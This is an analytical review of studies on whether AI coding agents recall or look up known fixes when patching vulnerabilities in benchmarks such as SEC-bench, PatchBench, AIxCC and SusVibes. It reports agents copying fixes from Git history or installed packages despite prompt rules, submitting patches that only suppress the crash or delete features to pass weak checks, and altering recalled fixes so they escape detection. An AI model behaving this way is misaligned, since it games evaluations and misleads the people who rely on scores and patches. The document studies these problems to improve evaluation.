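In most of the Vul4J experiments, a model received a single function and wrote patches for it without running anything. An agent can search the whole repository, compile its changes and rerun the exploit until the crash stops. SEC-bench tests agents this way on vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects, and the best agents now pass nearly all of its 300 tasks. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% when Shen and colleagues ran it. Because the vulnerabilities are all public, Shen and colleagues measured how closely agents' patches for SEC-bench resembled the developers' own before they built PatchBench.

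### How SEC-bench works

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *SEC-bench* with language-model agents, starting from 898 candidate vulnerabilities. One agent made the old version of the project compile, another found or wrote a PoC, and a third prepared the reference patch. All three steps succeeded for 200 vulnerabilities. According to the SEC-bench website, the team added bugs in December 2025 from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source software with huge numbers of generated inputs. This probably explains the growth to 300 tasks. *AgenticRepair* (2026), which describes a repair system tested on SEC-bench, reports that the 300 tasks come from 34 repositories.

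SEC-bench relies on sanitizers, tools that add memory checks to a program when it is compiled. If the program reads or writes memory illegally, the sanitizer reports the error and the crash stack, the chain of functions running at the time. The agent receives this report, the PoC and the repository. Its patch passes if the project compiles and the PoC no longer triggers a sanitizer error, with no check that the program still works.

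In 2025, the best agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and passed 34.0% of the original 200 tasks. Better models probably explain most of the improvement since then, but the set of tasks has also changed, and Shen and colleagues allowed $5 per task, compared with $1.50 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the earlier runs.

Some of the reference patches differ from the upstream ones. The agent that prepared them kept only the changes related to the vulnerability, and if no developer commit worked, it wrote a patch itself. A match with a patch that this agent wrote can't be recall of the developers' fix. Shen and colleagues write that they compared agents' patches with "developer patches", but do not say whether these were the original commits or SEC-bench's edited versions.

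Lee and colleagues also removed ready-made patches from the bug reports but kept the discussions between developers and bug reporters. An agent that sees a discussion of how to fix the bug may well write something close to the developers' patch without recalling it from training.

### From CodeBLEU to DiffBLEU

CodeBLEU, which combines shared tokens with shared program structure, compares two pieces of code. A patch is a set of edits, and CodeBLEU can't tell an added line from a deleted one. Its score also falls when two patches differ only in their comments or error messages, and if it compares whole functions, the unchanged code dominates the result. Shen and colleagues made three changes to deal with these problems:

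- Tokens from added and deleted lines count as different tokens, so an added `return` can't match a deleted one.
- Comments disappear, and a placeholder replaces each literal (a number or piece of text written directly in the code).
- The syntax and data-flow parts look only at code related to the patch, such as the conditions that decide whether a changed line runs and the statements that supply its variables.

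The result is DiffBLEU:

DiffBLEU = 0.3 × BLEU(edits) + 0.3 × BLEU_weighted(edits) + 0.2 × Match_syntax(context) + 0.2 × Match_dataflow(context)

Shen and colleagues count a patch as memorized if it scores above 0.75. Here is an invented example:

```
developers   - if (len > 64) return -1;
             + if (len > size) return -1;  /* v1 headers had 64 bytes */

agent        - if (len > 64) return -1;
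             + if (len >= size) return -2;
```

After the comment is gone and placeholders have replaced `64`, `-1` and `-2`, each patch has 18 tokens, nine deleted and nine added. The only remaining difference is `>` against `>=`. These are the shares of the agent's token sequences that also appear in the developers' patch:

| Sequence length | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 17/18 | 15/17 | 13/16 | 11/15 |

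These shares give a BLEU of about 0.84. If keywords count five times as much as other tokens when single tokens are compared, the weighted version is about 0.85. Suppose that 80% of the syntax subtrees and all of the data-flow links match. Then:

DiffBLEU = 0.3 × 0.84 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 1.00 ≈ 0.87

The agent's patch therefore counts as memorized, even though it returns a different error code and wrongly rejects input of exactly `size` bytes. As Shen and colleagues point out, a high score doesn't mean a patch is correct.

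Half of the tokens in this example come from the deleted line, which was in the file the agent received. Any patch that replaces this line shares those tokens, so BLEU would be 0.45 even if none of the new tokens matched. Small replacements like this one can therefore get a considerable BLEU score from the deleted code alone.

The weights also limit which patches can count as memorized. If the surrounding code in the two patches has nothing in common, the score can't exceed 0.6, however similar the edits are. If the surrounding code matches perfectly, the two BLEU scores need to average only about 0.58 for the patch to count as memorized. DiffBLEU is therefore most likely to flag a patch that edits the same place as the developers' patch, and two solvers who understand the bug will often choose the same place.

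### Two patches for openexr

Codex's patch for the image library openexr, the near-verbatim match described earlier, has the developers' boundary check but also a new comment, a slightly different error message and a changed loop bound.

DiffBLEU ignores the comment and treats the two messages as the same placeholder, so the two checks become almost identical, differing mainly in the loop bound. Shen and colleagues do not report the pair's score, but they present the similarity as a sign of possible contamination.

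The resemblance is weak evidence that Codex reproduced the patch from memory. A boundary check is the standard fix when a program reads or writes past the end of a buffer, and the sanitizer report helps an agent find where to put it. Codex could have learned how openexr reports errors by reading nearby functions. Its patch differs from the developers' in the error message, the part where wording can vary most.

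The changed loop bound suggests that Codex did some work of its own, unless a later version of openexr contains the same change. If one does, Codex may have remembered the later code, and the changed bound would be better evidence of recall than the check. Comparing the patch with later versions of the file would resolve this.

### The model alone and the model as an agent

Shen and colleagues tested three models in two settings. In the first, a model received the function or structure that the developers had changed, along with macros from the header files, and wrote a patch without running anything. In the second, the model worked as an agent with the full repository, the PoC and the commands to compile and test its patch. These are the shares of patches that scored above 0.75, with the corresponding number out of 300:

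| Model | Alone | As an agent | Agent software |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.3% (25) | 22.0% (66) | Codex |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.7% (32) | 27.7% (83) | Claude Code |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.0% (39) | 24.3% (73) | OpenHands |
| Average | 11% | 25% | |

The 25% is a share of patches and doesn't measure how much recall raised the score. Codex passed 292 of the 300 tasks. Even if all 66 of its flagged patches passed and GPT-5.6 Sol needed recall for every one, Codex would have passed 226 tasks, or 75%, without recall. Any recalled fixes that DiffBLEU missed could lower this figure further.

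The lenient pass rule probably explains more of the 97.3% than recall of the developers' patches does. Codex changed a function on the crash stack in 81% of its patches. In 92 of the tasks, the developers fixed the bug outside the crash stack, but 64% of Codex's patches for those tasks still changed a function on the stack and stopped the PoC. Many of these patches may only suppress the crash, and few are likely to be copies of the developers' fixes.

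### What the validation tested

To validate DiffBLEU, Shen and colleagues took two random samples of 100 tasks from ARVO, a collection of reproducible OSS-Fuzz vulnerabilities, and had the model Kimi K2.6 write patches. Three security researchers compared each patch's control flow, variables, statements and error handling with those of the developers' version, and decided by majority vote whether the two were substantially similar.

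The first sample was used to choose a threshold for each metric, and the second to test it. DiffBLEU separated similar from dissimilar patches better than exact match, CodeBLEU and the other metrics tested. On the second sample, it had no false positives and a false omission rate of 1.1%, meaning the labellers judged 1.1% of the patches below the threshold similar.

"No false positives" means that DiffBLEU flagged no patch that the labellers considered dissimilar. It doesn't mean that the model had memorized every flagged patch, because nobody knew which patches came from memory. The labels and DiffBLEU's error rates would have been the same if Kimi K2.6 had worked out every fix for itself.

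The sample is small even for a test of similarity. With 100 patches, a false omission rate of 1.1% means one missed patch out of roughly 90 below the threshold, so DiffBLEU flagged at most 13. Even if all 13 were flagged correctly, the true error rate among flagged patches could still be about 20%. The labellers' criteria also overlap heavily with what DiffBLEU measures, so good agreement between them is less surprising.

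Testing whether DiffBLEU can detect recall would require patches whose origin is known. For example, researchers could fine-tune an open model on the fixes for half of the tasks and measure how well the score separates that half from the rest.

DiffBLEU drops comments and anonymizes literals, which makes it better at measuring similarity but worse at detecting recall. If the agent in the invented example had also written `/* v1 headers had 64 bytes */`, the score would still be 0.87, even though such a comment would be strong evidence of recall, as in the earlier Bayesian example. DiffBLEU does keep variable and function names, but matching an unusual new name raises the score little more than matching an ordinary one.

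People could recover the lost evidence with a second comparison, checking the flagged patches for comments, error messages and arbitrary numbers that match the developers' and appear nowhere else in the repository. The three agents produced 222 flagged patches in total, few enough to check by hand.

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the companies do not disclose their training data, and write that the study is therefore not meant to identify exactly what the models memorized. They present it instead as a warning that models can train on old patches and produce very similar ones without reasoning about the cause of the vulnerability. The figures show that the patches are similar, but not how much reasoning went into them.

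### Why agents' patches come closer to the developers'

For all three models, the share of flagged patches at least roughly doubled when the model ran as an agent. Shen and colleagues suggest that agents gather better context, which helps the model produce more of what it has memorized. For example, a familiar test file or a nearby function could prompt the model to reproduce the project's later code.

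However, when the model ran alone, it already had the function that the developers changed, which should be one of the best cues for a model that has memorized the repaired version. The agents had to find that function themselves. The extra context must therefore have helped in some way other than showing where the developers made their fix.

Better context also helps a model that remembers nothing. Some fixes, like the earlier one with the constant `PLSTATE_INIT`, use a name from outside the function. A model working alone may have to guess such a name, while an agent can look it up. An agent can also see which error code neighbouring functions return and how they free memory. All of this would bring its patch closer to the developers' by convergence. (The macros that Shen and colleagues included would have supplied some of these names to the model alone.)

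By the same reasoning, a close match from the model alone may be better evidence of recall than one from an agent, especially if the patch uses a project-specific name that was not in the prompt. Shen and colleagues do not report how many of the patches in the 11% contain such a name.

Agents also produce more working patches, because they can correct compilation errors and try again if the PoC still crashes the program. A working patch is more likely than a broken one to resemble the developers' patch. The paper gives no pass rate for the models alone, so it is impossible to tell how much this matters. For GPT-5.6 Sol, if every flagged patch worked, 66 of the agent's 292 working patches would be flagged, or 23%. The model alone would have the same share if it had produced 111 working patches, a pass rate of 37%. At that rate, the whole increase could come from having more working patches,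 with no increase in recall.

A third possibility is that the agent looked up the fix. A repository set back to the faulty version may still include later commits in its Git history. In one case in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026), an agent with access to such a history searched once for the issue number, found a commit with the same change as the upstream fix, and followed it almost line for line. DiffBLEU would probably count the resulting patch as memorized, even though the agent found the fix in the Git history.

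Removing later commits has also lowered some models' scores on other benchmarks. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 57.5% to 50.6% on SWE-Bench-Pro, another set of repair tasks for agents. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each lost between three and four points, and other models barely changed. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports that none of eight models scored higher on a multilingual version of SWE-bench after the same removal, and that Claude Opus 4.7 lost eight points.

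Shen and colleagues do not say whether their SEC-bench containers still held later commits. They turned off web search for the PatchBench runs but do not mention doing so for the similarity study. Only agents can look up a fix, so lookup would widen the gap between the two settings, though it probably wouldn't account for all of it. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 displayed the commit containing the fix in about 5% of SWE-Bench-Pro tasks, while the increases on SEC-bench were between 11 and 17 percentage points. But the rate depends on the instructions. When the prompt told two Qwen models to inspect the history, they scored 17 and 21 points higher than without it. The agents' command logs would show how often they looked up fixes on SEC-bench.

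### The missing control

The study doesn't report how often these agents write patches with similarity scores above 0.75 when they can't have seen the fix. This rate is P(match | no recall) in the earlier Bayesian calculation, and without it we can't tell whether the 25% is mostly recall or mostly convergence. The most direct way to estimate it is to run the same agents on vulnerabilities fixed after the models' training cutoffs.

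In 2025, Lee and colleagues compared models' pass rates, but not the similarity of their patches to the developers', on 15 vulnerabilities from before each model's cutoff and 15 from after it. GPT-4o repaired five of the older vulnerabilities and six of the newer ones, while Claude 3 Haiku repaired three and two, for a total of eight repairs in each group. Across all measures, including PoC writing, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.27).

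With so few tasks, a difference of 20 percentage points in the repair rate could easily have gone unnoticed. Lee and colleagues also sorted the vulnerabilities by the date their CVE numbers were reserved. A project may publish a fix before requesting a number, so some fixes in the newer group could still have been in the training data.

A similarity study would need to sort the tasks by fix date, delete later commits from the containers and turn off web search. It should also compare old and new patches of similar length, because if the newer fixes were longer, agents would match them less often even if they recalled none of the fixes. In the original 200 tasks, the average reference patch changed 17 lines but the longest changed 650, so many must be much shorter than the average.

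The three explanations predict different results. If the similarity comes from recall, the agents' share of similar patches should be much lower for new vulnerabilities than for old ones. If it comes from convergence, the shares should be about equal, and agents should still produce similar patches more often than the models alone do. If it comes from lookup, removing the history should lower the agents' share even on the old tasks.

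The control would need a few hundred new vulnerabilities. Suppose an agent scored above 0.75 on 22% of 300 old tasks and 15% of 100 new ones (invented figures). The 95% confidence interval for the seven-point difference would run from about −1 to 15 points, so recall could explain none of the old matches or most of them. With 300 new tasks and the same percentages, it would run from about 1 to 13 points.

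## AIxCC and PatchBench: vulnerabilities that no published patch fits

Researchers can also make recall harder by testing models on vulnerabilities that have no published fix, or whose published fix no longer fits the code. For its AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), the US defence research agency DARPA had experts write new vulnerabilities by hand. For PatchBench, Shen and colleagues moved old vulnerabilities into newer code and rewrote the code around them.

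### Hand-written vulnerabilities

In AIxCC, which ran from 2023 to 2025, teams built systems to find and patch vulnerabilities in open-source projects without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), analysed the final, in which seven systems worked for about 143 hours. The final included 63 vulnerabilities, 40 in C and 23 in Java. To keep the answers out of training data, the organizers wrote most of the vulnerabilities themselves, drawing on historical flaws. A few were real, previously unknown flaws found during preparation.

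According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 vulnerabilities and patched 43 (68%). These figures are a poor measure of repair skill, because a system usually had to find a flaw before it could patch it, and some systems stopped working partway through. One team lost most of its patch points because of a bug in its submission code. The winning system, Team Atlanta's Atlantis, submitted 37 distinct patches, and 83.8% of them were correct.

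Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested patching separately. They gave two agents a working PoC and a crash report for each vulnerability. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code and MultiRetrieval, a simple patching agent from Atlantis. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose training data ended in October 2024, before the final. Each agent had three runs per vulnerability, with up to three patches per run. Two experts then reviewed the patches that compiled, stopped the PoC and passed the project's tests.

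| Agent | Passed the automatic checks | Correct on manual review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 of 63 | 33 of 63 |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 of 63 | 31 of 63 |

A model that could not have trained on the organizers' fixes still repaired about half of the vulnerabilities. Many of these had textbook fixes, such as adding a missing boundary check. A few were backdoors labelled with the word "flag", as in a hacking contest, and the agent only had to delete them. Others were much harder, including seven Java vulnerabilities that no system patched. Four of those seven were infinite loops, for which the crash report gives little idea of where the fault is.

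### Newer agents on the same vulnerabilities

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports results for ten combinations of general-purpose agents and newer models. Each combination had one run per vulnerability, with up to three attempts per run, and received error messages after each failure. Team members reviewed all 630 resulting patches by hand.

The best combination correctly patched about 45 of the 63 vulnerabilities (71%) and the weakest about 36 (57%), compared with Claude Code's 33 a year earlier. The 33 came from three runs combined, so the real improvement may be larger. Between 20% and 40% of the patches that passed the automatic checks were still wrong. The most common problem was a change to the program's normal behavior, such as a null check that also skipped later steps.

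The improvement is unlikely to come from recalling the organizers' fixes, because Team Atlanta wrote in March 2026 that the challenge details were still going through the release process. But the projects are public. If an organizer planted a flaw by altering an existing function, a model that had memorized the original could restore it without having seen a patch. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many of the flaws could be fixed this way.

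When a synthetic flaw is based on a historical one, a model may also recall the historical fix. One challenge was a variant of the Log4j vulnerability, in which attackers could make a logging library load code from their own server through a Java lookup service called JNDI. Many agents limited JNDI to certain protocols, which Team Atlanta's reviewers rejected because the correct fix is to disable the lookups completely. In December 2021, Log4j's developers had also restricted the protocols in one release, then turned JNDI off by default in the next. The agents may have recalled the first fix, although restricting protocols is a common idea that they could have reached independently.

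### How PatchBench moves an old vulnerability

Shen and colleagues argue that writing vulnerabilities by hand is too expensive on a large scale. PatchBench instead starts from historical vulnerabilities in the ARVO collection.

Other researchers had already moved old bugs between versions, but they did so to test fuzzers, which search for crashes using generated inputs. *ARVO* (2026) describes one such effort, Magma, which originally put 118 bugs into newer versions of seven projects and had to adapt the patches by hand. *ARVO* automated a similar process and put 45 old vulnerabilities into a single version of one project. Neither effort needed to disguise the code because a fuzzer, unlike a code model, can't have memorized the fix.

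PatchBench's construction has these main steps:

1. **Select the vulnerability.** Shen and colleagues keep only vulnerabilities that the developers fixed outside the crash stack. They also compare the crash stack with the stack at the moment the program first reaches the developers' change. At most half of all the functions in the two stacks may appear in both. If the stacks were `main, parse, compile` and `main, run, read`, they would share one function out of five, so the vulnerability would qualify.
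2. **Reverse the fix.** Lines that the developers added become deletions, and lines that they deleted become additions. Applying this reversed patch to repaired code brings the vulnerability back.
3. **Find the newest version where this works.** The reversed patch must apply, the project must compile, the PoC must cause the same error, and the developers' patch must remove it. If a commit meets these conditions, the search continues in the newer half of the remaining history, and otherwise in the older half. About ten trials are enough for 1,000 commits.
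4. **Rewrite the code.** Automatic tools rename variables, change loops, swap blocks and operands, and add confusing code. They also make one random structural change to each affected function or structure, such as moving a condition into a function of its own. The researchers repair any rewrite that breaks the program.
5. **Write the reference patch.** The researchers adapt the developers' fix to the rewritten code, trimming it or dropping the task where necessary.
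6. **Check that the task is testable.** The project needs a working fuzzer and a test suite.

An invented one-line fix shows what happens to the code:

```
developers' fix in 2019           + if (len > size) return -1;
reversed patch on 2025 code       - if (len > size) return -1;
reference patch after rewriting   + if (capacity < count) return -1;
```

The search in step 3 can miss the newest suitable version. It assumes that if the reversed patch fails on one version, it will fail on every later one, so an unrelated build failure could send the search into the older half too early. The task would still be valid, but its code would be closer to the historical version than necessary.

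Step 5 caught some bad patches in ARVO. In Skia, a graphics library, the commit credited with fixing a buffer overflow only deleted a macro, which changed how the program interpreted the fuzzer's input. The PoC no longer caused a crash, but the overflow remained.

The finished benchmark has 213 tasks from 32 projects. The developers' patch no longer applies as written, but a model that has memorized it could still adapt it to the new names, as with rewritten Defects4J bugs. In the example above, the check is the same as in 2019.

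Moving the vulnerability into a newer version also leaves the original fix among the earlier commits in the Git history, so deleting only the later ones doesn't hide it. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, the agent that copied a fix from the history was working on a bug that had come back, and it followed the fix for the earlier occurrence. Shen and colleagues do not mention removing the Git history.

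### Checking more than the PoC

PatchBench tests each patch in two ways. For the security check, Shen and colleagues use fuzzing to generate more inputs that trigger the same vulnerability, and the patched program must handle all of them without a memory error. They fuzz for ten minutes along the path the PoC takes, then more broadly for another ten. The first stage found a median of 33 new crashing inputs per vulnerability, and the second found four.

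The other check tests for broken behaviour. On harmless inputs, the patched program must produce no memory errors and give the same output as the program with the reference patch. It must also pass every project test that the reference version passes. A task counts as solved only if the patch passes both the security and behaviour checks.

These are the results for five of the 11 agents:

| Agent | Stopped the PoC | Passed the security check | Solved |
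|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis with newer models | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |

Judged by the PoC alone, GPT-5 would rank far above Gemini 3.5 Flash, although Gemini solved slightly more tasks. On 81 tasks, Codex stopped the PoC but failed the stricter checks. In 41 of these, it had added a local check near the crash that other inputs could bypass. Some agents stopped the crash by deleting the feature. In one nDPI task, Buttercup, which came second in AIxCC, deleted the entire block that extracts metadata from encrypted connections.

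Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased Codex's solve rate only from 59.2% to 61.5%. Sixty-seven of the 213 tasks were not solved by any agent.

On manual review, 7.1% of the Codex patches that had passed the stricter checks still left part of the cause unfixed. If these patches were not counted as solved, Codex's solved rate would be about 55%.

### Inflation from weak validation and from recall

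Averaged over the 11 agents, 83.1% of patches stopped the PoC but only 45.3% solved the task, which Shen and colleagues report as a 1.83-fold inflation. The difference consists of patches that stopped the PoC but failed the stricter checks. Because both rates score the same patches on the same tasks, the inflation does not measure the effect of memorization.

Inflation from recall is a different quantity, and strict validation does not remove it, because a recalled fix may be correct. To measure this inflation, researchers would compare an agent's scores on the same tasks, under the same checks, when it can and can't recall the fixes.

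The AIxCC results show that weak validation can cause inflation of this size by itself. Claude Code passed the automatic checks, which included the projects' tests, on 1.6 times as many vulnerabilities as it correctly repaired, and MultiRetrieval on 1.8 times as many. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had no fixes from the organizers to recall. Validation also misses inadequate patches for ordinary CVEs. In *P2Patch* (2026), an automated attacker got around patches that had passed validation in 41% of runs on 101 C, C++ and Java vulnerabilities.

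Codex's PoC pass rates suggest that recall did little to raise its SEC-bench score. It passed 97.3% of the tasks there and 97.2% on PatchBench, where none of its patches counted as a near-copy of the reference. Codex could evidently stop a PoC without reproducing the developers' patch, often with just a check near the crash. Weaker agents could still have depended on recall, but Shen and colleagues report a SEC-bench pass rate only for Codex, so the same comparison can't be made for them.

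Recalling the upstream patch might help more under the stricter checks, which require the agent to find the actual cause and match the reference program's output. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* that the tests developers add with a fix can encode details such as where the cause is and how best to fix it. A model that remembers the developers' choices would have an advantage on such tests. But PatchBench does not seem to reject many good patches over arbitrary choices. Shen and colleagues reviewed the 18 Codex patches that failed only the output comparison, and none had properly fixed the vulnerability.

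The 59.2% therefore doesn't measure how much recall helped. SEC-bench has different tasks and no comparable score under the same strict checks.

### Why near-copies almost disappeared

Shen and colleagues also applied DiffBLEU, their similarity metric, to three agents' patches on PatchBench. The shares above the 0.75 threshold were far lower than on SEC-bench:

| Agent | SEC-bench | PatchBench |
|---|---|---|
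| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 27.7% | 1.4% |
| OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 24.3% | 0.9% |

One would expect this if moving and rewriting the vulnerabilities had stopped the agents from reproducing memorized patches, but two other differences between the benchmarks would also lower similarity, even for agents that had memorized none.

First, the vulnerabilities in PatchBench were chosen because their fixes are hard to locate. About 40% of the agents' patches scored zero. According to Shen and colleagues, a zero means that a patch edited entirely different places from the reference patch, so these patches could not be near-copies of it.

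Location probably doesn't explain the whole fall in Codex's share of near-copies, from 22% on SEC-bench to zero on PatchBench. Even if every SEC-bench patch had been in the right place, and the only change on PatchBench was that 40% were now elsewhere, the share would have fallen only to about 13%.

The second difference is that the reference patches are rewritten too. In the invented example, the reference is `if (capacity < count) return -1;`. An agent that works out the fix independently may well write `if (count > capacity) return -1;`, which is equivalent but shares fewer token sequences with the reference. Swapped operands and added code make an independent fix less likely to match the reference, so fewer matches do not necessarily mean less recall.

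A remembered fix translated into the new names could also fall below the threshold, for instance if the model keeps the developers' original order of operands. The near-zero shares are good evidence that agents rarely produced close copies of the PatchBench references, but they don't show how often agents used the idea behind a remembered fix.

Existing data could help separate these explanations. If the agents' near-copy rate is already close to zero on the 92 SEC-bench tasks that the developers fixed outside the crash stack, the selection of harder tasks explains most of the fall. If it is still around 20%, the moving and rewriting must have had a large effect, through lost recall, reduced convergence or both.

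### A matched experiment

To isolate recall, researchers would need to give the same agent the same vulnerabilities in three forms: in their original code, moved to newer code, and moved and rewritten. All three would need the same strict validation and budget, with no access to the web or Git history. Comparing the first two would show the effect of the move, and comparing the last two would show the effect of rewriting.

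*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes a way to change how a repository's code looks and still evaluate every patch with the original tests. The agent edits a transformed version of the repository, and a tool called SchrodingerRepo converts the result into a patch for the original. The paper uses SWE-bench tasks rather than security vulnerabilities, but with a similar tool, PatchBench could run the same crashing and harmless inputs on patches for the rewritten and unrewritten code.

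As with the rewritten Defects4J bugs, part of any fall in the score could come from added difficulty. The researchers would measure that part by repeating the experiment on vulnerabilities that developers fixed after the model's training cutoff, then subtract it from the original fall. The two groups would need to be similar in patch length, type of flaw and distance from the crash. The estimate of recall would still miss any remembered fix that the agent could translate into the rewritten code.

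PatchBench is probably just large enough to compare an agent's scores on the original and rewritten tasks, if researchers compare the results task by task. In a hypothetical example, an agent solves 25 of the 213 tasks only in their original form and 12 only in their rewritten form. Its score would be six percentage points lower on the rewritten tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 12 points.

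## SusVibes: scores with and without recalled fixes

PatchBench changes the code so that a remembered fix no longer fits as written. Endor Labs, a software security company, instead leaves the tasks in the SusVibes benchmark unchanged. It searches each agent's work for signs of recall and recalculates the score without the recalled solutions.

### Rewriting a feature that once had a flaw

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2025) introduced SusVibes to test "vibe coding", in which a user describes what a program should do and an agent writes the code with little human review. The agent gets a feature request instead of a bug report. Each feature comes from an open-source Python project whose developers first wrote it with a vulnerability that they later fixed.

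To make a task, Zhao and colleagues take the project as it was just before the fix and have an agent delete the code for the feature, including the vulnerable lines. A second agent then describes the missing feature without mentioning the security problem. The agent under test has to implement the missing feature. The project's older tests check that the feature works, and the tests the developers added with the fix check that the vulnerability is gone. The agent never sees the security tests. Some of these tests might have accepted only the developers' own implementation, so Zhao and colleagues reviewed them all by hand and revised the ones that were too narrow.

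One SusVibes task asks for Django's `verify_password()`, which checks a password against its stored hash. If an account has no usable password, the obvious code rejects the attempt immediately. Django takes longer to respond when the username doesn't exist, so an attacker can find valid usernames by timing the replies. The developers fixed this by making the function hash a dummy password before it returns. Claude 4 Sonnet, running in SWE-agent, wrote the obvious version, which worked but was insecure.

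The current version of SusVibes has 186 tasks. On these, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet passed the functional tests 57.0% of the time, but only 11.8% of its solutions also passed the security tests. (A solution that doesn't work never counts as secure.)

Recall can help or hurt on these tasks. The average upstream solution has 175 lines, of which about 30 belong to the security fix. A model may have memorized the vulnerable version of the feature, the repaired version, or both. Reproducing the repaired version raises its security score, while reproducing the vulnerable version makes it pass the functional tests but fail the security tests.

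### How Endor Labs looks for recall

Endor Labs (2026) launched a public leaderboard for SusVibes in April, using the 200 tasks the benchmark had at the time. It had first repeated some of the original experiments. For Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, it got a security pass rate of 6.5%, against 6.0% in the paper, and the same functional pass rate of 44.0%. These similar results support its test set-up, but they are not evidence for its later judgements about recall.

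Some agents had taken fixes from the Git history, so Endor Labs added rules to the prompt that forbid searching the history or the web, or recovering an existing fix by any other method. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) counts recall from training as a violation of the last rule. Luca Compagna, a researcher at Endor Labs, grants that using remembered knowledge isn't necessarily wrong in ordinary programming, but he wants the benchmark to measure reasoning from the code at hand. These violations need not be deliberate, since an agent can easily avoid running a search, but it is much less clear how a model could avoid using what it learned in training.

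Compagna (2026), in *OpenAI Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol*, describes four checks that can flag a solution:

- The agent's log shows it looking up the fix in the Git history, on the web or in another copy of the code.
- The patch has a similarity of at least 0.90 to the upstream patch, or contains at least 70% of the security fix.
- The patch shares distinctive text with the upstream patch, or the log contains remarks that suggest the model remembered the fix.
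- The patch passes a security test that demands details almost nobody would guess.

A language model then goes through the log of each flagged solution step by step and classifies whether the agent cheated and how, with a confidence level. Endor Labs removes the confirmed cases from the score, so its published results depend heavily on the model's classifications.

In the June 2026 audit, Compagna reports 182 confirmed violations, of which 137 (75%) were recall. Six others involved repaired code that was already in the workspace, and the remaining 39 involved Git history or the web. The counts for individual runs on the same leaderboard add up to 202, and Compagna doesn't explain the difference. Runs with Claude models had most of the cases. For example, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 30, while Codex with GPT-5.5 had three.

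The audit cut the security score of Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 from 23.5% to 14.5%. The drop reflects both recalled fixes and scoring errors that Compagna corrected. One patch for the image library Pillow, for instance, had received credit for security despite failing its only security test. The number of tasks also seems to have changed, because the percentages fit a total of 166 before the audit and 179 after it. The nine-point drop therefore doesn't measure the effect of recall alone.

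### Comments, typos and CVE numbers

Compagna considers the strongest signs of recall to be long comments copied word for word, unusual phrases, typos, exact configuration names, and CVE numbers that don't appear in the prompt. An unaided solver would be very unlikely to match most of these details, as with the distinctive comment in the earlier Bayesian example.

A CVE number in the model's output shows that the model knows about the vulnerability, even when the prompt doesn't mention one. But the model could have learned the number from a security advisory without seeing the patch. A typo from a comment in the patch is better evidence that the model saw the repaired code or a copy of it.

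Compagna's main example comes from `namedfile`, a package that handles uploaded files for the content management system Plone. When a visitor opens an uploaded file, the browser can display it as part of the site or download it. Displaying some file types is dangerous because they can contain scripts. The upstream fix uses lists of allowed and forbidden types to decide which files a browser may display.

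The model's patch had the same security-related imports, list logic and comments as the upstream fix. One comment began "You can control which mimetypes may be shown inline", followed by a note that others must always be downloaded. The reviewing model classified the patch as recall with high confidence.

The comment is much better evidence of recall than the rest. Lists of allowed and forbidden types are a standard way to restrict uploads, and that design partly explains the imports. It doesn't explain the wording of the comment, which Compagna notes wasn't in the problem statement.

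Copied text alone can't show whether a model remembered a fix or looked it up. In a task from the template library Mako, Claude Opus 4.8 found a repaired copy of the code among the installed packages and copied the function character for character, including a comment that cited an issue number. Someone who saw only the patch could easily have taken that comment for a sign of recall, but the agent's log shows that it came from the installed package.

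The Plone comment also doesn't show that the model needed to recall the fix to pass. Without recalling it, the model might still have restricted which files a browser displays, but written a different comment.

Some close matches turn out to have good explanations. When Compagna tested Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent's patch for a task from `django-rest-registration` was identical to the upstream one:

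```
self._salt = self._calculate_salt(data)
self._signer = Signer(salt=self._salt)
```

The problem statement required `_salt` and `_signer` to be set, and the file already contained `_calculate_salt()` and `Signer`. There was almost no other sensible way to write these two lines, so the reviewing model classified the match as convergence.

It reached the same verdict on GPT-5.6 Sol's version of `verify_password()`, which contained five of the seven lines in the security fix. Hashing a dummy password is the obvious way to hide the timing difference, and Django's existing code included an explanation of why timing mattered. The model also wrote its own comments and, unlike the developers, didn't cite issue #20760.

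### Recall-then-diverge

A model may write a remembered fix and then change it so much that the final patch no longer resembles the upstream one. Compagna, in *Best in Class, Novel in Method*, calls this "recall-then-diverge" and describes it in runs of Claude Code with Claude Opus 5. The pattern became apparent in a task from the web library aiohttp because the task's security test required a very specific error message. Comparisons of final patches had missed the pattern, so Endor Labs began to examine every edit.

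It now measures how much of the security fix the agent's first draft contains, how high that share rises and how suddenly. It also checks whether the agent wrote a distinctive piece of text before it could have read it anywhere. An invented example shows how this can separate two agents whose final patches are equally similar to the upstream one:

| Stage | Agent A: share of the fix's lines | Agent B: share of the fix's lines |
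|---|---|---|
| First edit | 90% | 10% |
| After the first test run | 65% | 30% |
| Final patch | 40% | 40% |

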